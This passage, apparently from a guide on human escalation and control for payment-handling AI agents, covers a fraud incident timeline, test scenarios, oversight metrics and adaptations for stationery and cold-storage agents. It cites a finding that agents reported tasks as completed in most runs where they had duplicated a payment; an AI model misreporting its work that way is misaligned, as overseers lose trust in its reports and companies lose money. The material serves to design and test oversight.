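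| Fri 14:11 | Software calls the financial controller | Bank's list of unfinished transfers attached | Finance manager, with no power to approve |
| Fri 14:17 | The controller accepts | New owner recorded | Financial controller |
| Fri 14:21 | The controller calls the supplier on the number in the contract, then asks the bank to recall €9,200 | Recall pending | Financial controller |
| Fri 14:24 | The controller terminates the run. Software revokes the agent's access and cancels T-986 | No access, no drafts | Financial controller |
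| Fri 14:45 | The controller looks for other payments to the same account and finds none | Search recorded | Financial controller |
| Mon 09:30 | The bank returns €4,000 and reports that the rest has gone | €5,200 lost | Financial controller |
| Mon 10:15 | The finance director pays the supplier €18,400 by hand and marks INV-42 as paid | INV-42 closed to every agent | Matter closed |

The form couldn't detect that the manager had called the wrong number. A phone system that dialled the number from the contract would have prevented this mistake. Because each approval covers only one payment, the fraudster received €9,200 instead of the full €18,400.

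Blocking the agent doesn't stop a transfer that the bank has already accepted. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check authority only when they accept a request from those that check again before carrying it out. If the bank checks only on acceptance, a transfer it accepted at 14:09 would still go through after the stop at 14:10. The controller therefore needs the list of unfinished transfers.

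The company still owes the real supplier €18,400, so INV-42 costs it €23,600 in total. If the software released the reserved budget when the run ended, the company would appear to have more money than it did.

When the agent stops, the screen should clearly show what happened. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a stop that led back into the same stalled step. It also describes an error message that appeared for a change that had succeeded. For INV-42, the screen should list the €9,200 as paid and T-986 as blocked.

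### Testing the contract before use

The company can test the contract on a copy of its systems, with a simulated bank.

| Test | What the testers do | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Staged escalations | Mix 60 invoices with known problems into ordinary ones | The agent stops before each faulty payment and sends a correct packet |
| Absent owner | Have nobody answer, then have the first person answer after a deputy has accepted | Each offer goes out on time, the payment stays on hold, and the late answer has no effect |
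| Killed process | Kill the agent during the wait, and again after the bank accepts a payment but before the receipt is in the database | The bank shows one payment |
| Changed record | Change the account, amount or purchase order after the approval. In one case, change the account back | The agent asks again |
| Burst of requests | Change 300 suppliers' accounts in an hour, have two processes resume the same invoice, then press the emergency stop | The agent stops opening invoices at 20 escalations, pays no invoice twice, and stops within a minute |

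These tests resemble those in AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, which include handoff timeouts, corrupted packets, concurrent requests and delayed approvals. AWS advises companies to block any release that handles failures less well than the previous one. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running such tests at least monthly, with written pass criteria for each.

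Even 60 correct results out of 60 leave some doubt, because an agent that misses 5% of problems would still get all 60 right about one time in 20. The company needs many test cases for problems that the agent has to recognise by itself, but only a few for the €10,000 limit, which ordinary software enforces.

The simulated bank should sometimes respond late. In one of Li's tests, the agent sent a request and stopped waiting, and the service carried it out 90 seconds later. A simulated bank that always succeeds or fails immediately would never expose this fault.

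Testers should also check that the agent acts on its saved record. In two of 114 continuations that Li, Maeda and colleagues examined, a model repeated an address change that its notes clearly recorded as complete. The payment software therefore has to reject a second payment of the same invoice even when the checkpoint is correct.

For the changed-record test, the company has to decide which earlier work a change affects. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes software that follows the links between facts and tasks and marks everything that depends on a changed fact as out of date. If the company has no such links, it can repeat all the checks. This takes longer, but it is safe as long as the agent doesn't repeat the payments too.

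The company also needs to test its people. It could occasionally send the finance manager an invented fraudulent invoice that the bank can't pay, and record whether the manager catches it. The results would give the company its own catch rate to use in the break-even rule.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Share of the cases that needed a person in which the agent acted alone | A random sample of invoices paid without escalation, plus errors found later |
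| Needless escalations | Share of escalations that the agent could have settled under the existing rules | A monthly review of closed cases |
| Time to acceptance | From sending the packet until a person with authority accepts | The escalation log |
| Time to decision | From acceptance until the decision | The escalation log |
| Decisions later reversed | Share of decisions that somebody reverses or finds wrong within 60 days | Corrections, refunds and fraud reports |
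| Duplicate effects after resumption | Side effects that happened more than once, per 1,000 resumed runs | The bank's records and the outgoing mail log |

An escalation isn't needless just because the owner approves the payment. A phone call that confirms a new account has done its job.

Missed escalations are the hardest to count because they don't appear in the escalation log. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month and escalates 60, of which 45 needed a person. Reviewers check 200 of the other 940 and find one that the agent should have escalated. That suggests about five misses among the 940, or about 10% of the roughly 50 invoices that needed a person. With only one miss found, though, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 26.

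The log should also record whether a rule, the agent or a person started each escalation, much as the Alibaba experiment did. If a clerk often has to stop the agent before any trigger does, the triggers are missing cases they should catch.

The company should track missed and needless escalations together, because an agent can reduce one by increasing the other. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 resolved 23%, and 54% of its questions were relevant. Both models are now out of date, but an agent that behaves like Gemini needs help asking better questions, and one that behaves like GPT-5.4 needs more fixed triggers.

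The company should record the median and the slowest 5% for both times. The first run took 16 minutes to reach acceptance and another 36 to reach a decision. The second took 71 office minutes to reach acceptance, but over 15 hours passed by the clock, which is the delay a supplier waiting for its money experiences.

Few reversals may mean the decisions are good or nobody checks them. The company should therefore recheck a sample of approvals, including some that nobody has complained about.

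The count of duplicate payments has to come from the bank, because agents can't be relied on to report them. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. A duplicate counts even if the supplier later refunds it. *RetryBench* also scores unjustified retries that cause no duplicate, and an invoice company could log such retries as near misses.

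### Amazon's advice and its missing targets

AWS tells companies to monitor how long each handoff takes, how completely the context arrives and how often the collaboration succeeds. It also recommends recording handoffs to other agents separately from handoffs to people. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds the number of requests waiting for approval, and *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows* lists the escalation rate among its measures of whether an agent runs reliably.

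AWS suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks to establish what is normal, then setting alerts for departures from that. It doesn't set targets for how long a handoff should take or what share of handoffs should succeed, and it gives no formula for measuring whether the context is complete.

This makes sense for the escalation rate, which depends on the company's invoices. It works less well for time to acceptance. If the finance manager takes five hours to accept each case in the first month, five hours becomes normal and no alert goes off. Two to four weeks may also pass without any attempted fraud. Some targets can come from the contract, such as 30 minutes to accept and no duplicate payments. For the others, the company could start from its own baseline and decide whether that is good enough.

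Software can count how many of the eight packet fields are filled in, but the entries can still be wrong. Checking a few packets each month against the bank's records would catch some of these errors.

### A low-stakes agent

An agent that orders office stationery, with a limit of €50 per order and €500 per month, needs a much shorter contract. The limits, the payment keys and the termination clause stay, since a faulty agent could otherwise place the same order 100 times. The other changes are mostly reductions:

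- The packet can be two sentences and a link to the order.
- Any member of the office team can decide, without deputies or restatement.
- If nobody answers within two days, the agent skips the order.
- A checkpoint is optional if the agent can look up its past orders before it starts again.

The company can also approve routine orders in advance. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows standing approvals if each one covers a narrow pattern and somebody can revoke it. An approval could cover "printer paper from this shop, up to €40 a week", but not "all orders from this shop".

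The automation company UiPath offers a less controlled version, described in its *Escalations and Agent Memory*, last updated in December 2025. An agent can store a person's answer for three months and reuse it when a similar question comes up, comparing the new question with stored ones of up to 80 characters. This is convenient for low-stakes choices, such as which brand of pens to buy. But the invoice agent could take the answer to "This supplier changed its bank details. Pay?" and reuse it for a different supplier, so the company running the agent should leave the feature off.

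### An agent that cannot safely pause

Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a store of medicines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. If it stops and waits, the room warms up. Blocking the operation is therefore dangerous here, even though AWS describes it as the typical safe response when no reviewer answers.

The clause on work during the wait therefore changes most. When the agent escalates, a simple thermostat takes over and keeps the room at a fixed temperature. The agent can still send readings to the owner, but it can't change any settings. The thermostat also needs a check, because it can't cool the room if the compressor breaks. If the room keeps warming, software starts the backup unit without waiting for approval.

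The time limits depend on how fast the room warms, not on office hours. If the room is at 5 °C and warms by 1 °C every 20 minutes, it reaches 8 °C in an hour. Allowing ten minutes to accept, 20 to decide and 15 to act would leave a margin of 15 minutes if the first person contacted accepts. If a deputy needs another ten minutes to accept, the margin falls to five. The trigger has to fire early enough to leave time to try everyone on the list, and somebody has to be on duty at night.

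Approvals also expire faster. Switching off a cooling unit for repairs may be safe at the time of approval, when the temperature is 4 °C, but unsafe 20 minutes later, so software should check the temperature again just before it acts.

Under the invoice contract, software begins termination by revoking the agent's access, because an unpaid bill can wait. In the cold store, the thermostat or a person must confirm control of the cooling before the agent loses its access. But if the agent is actively causing harm, the person on duty should cut it off at once and run the cooling by hand.
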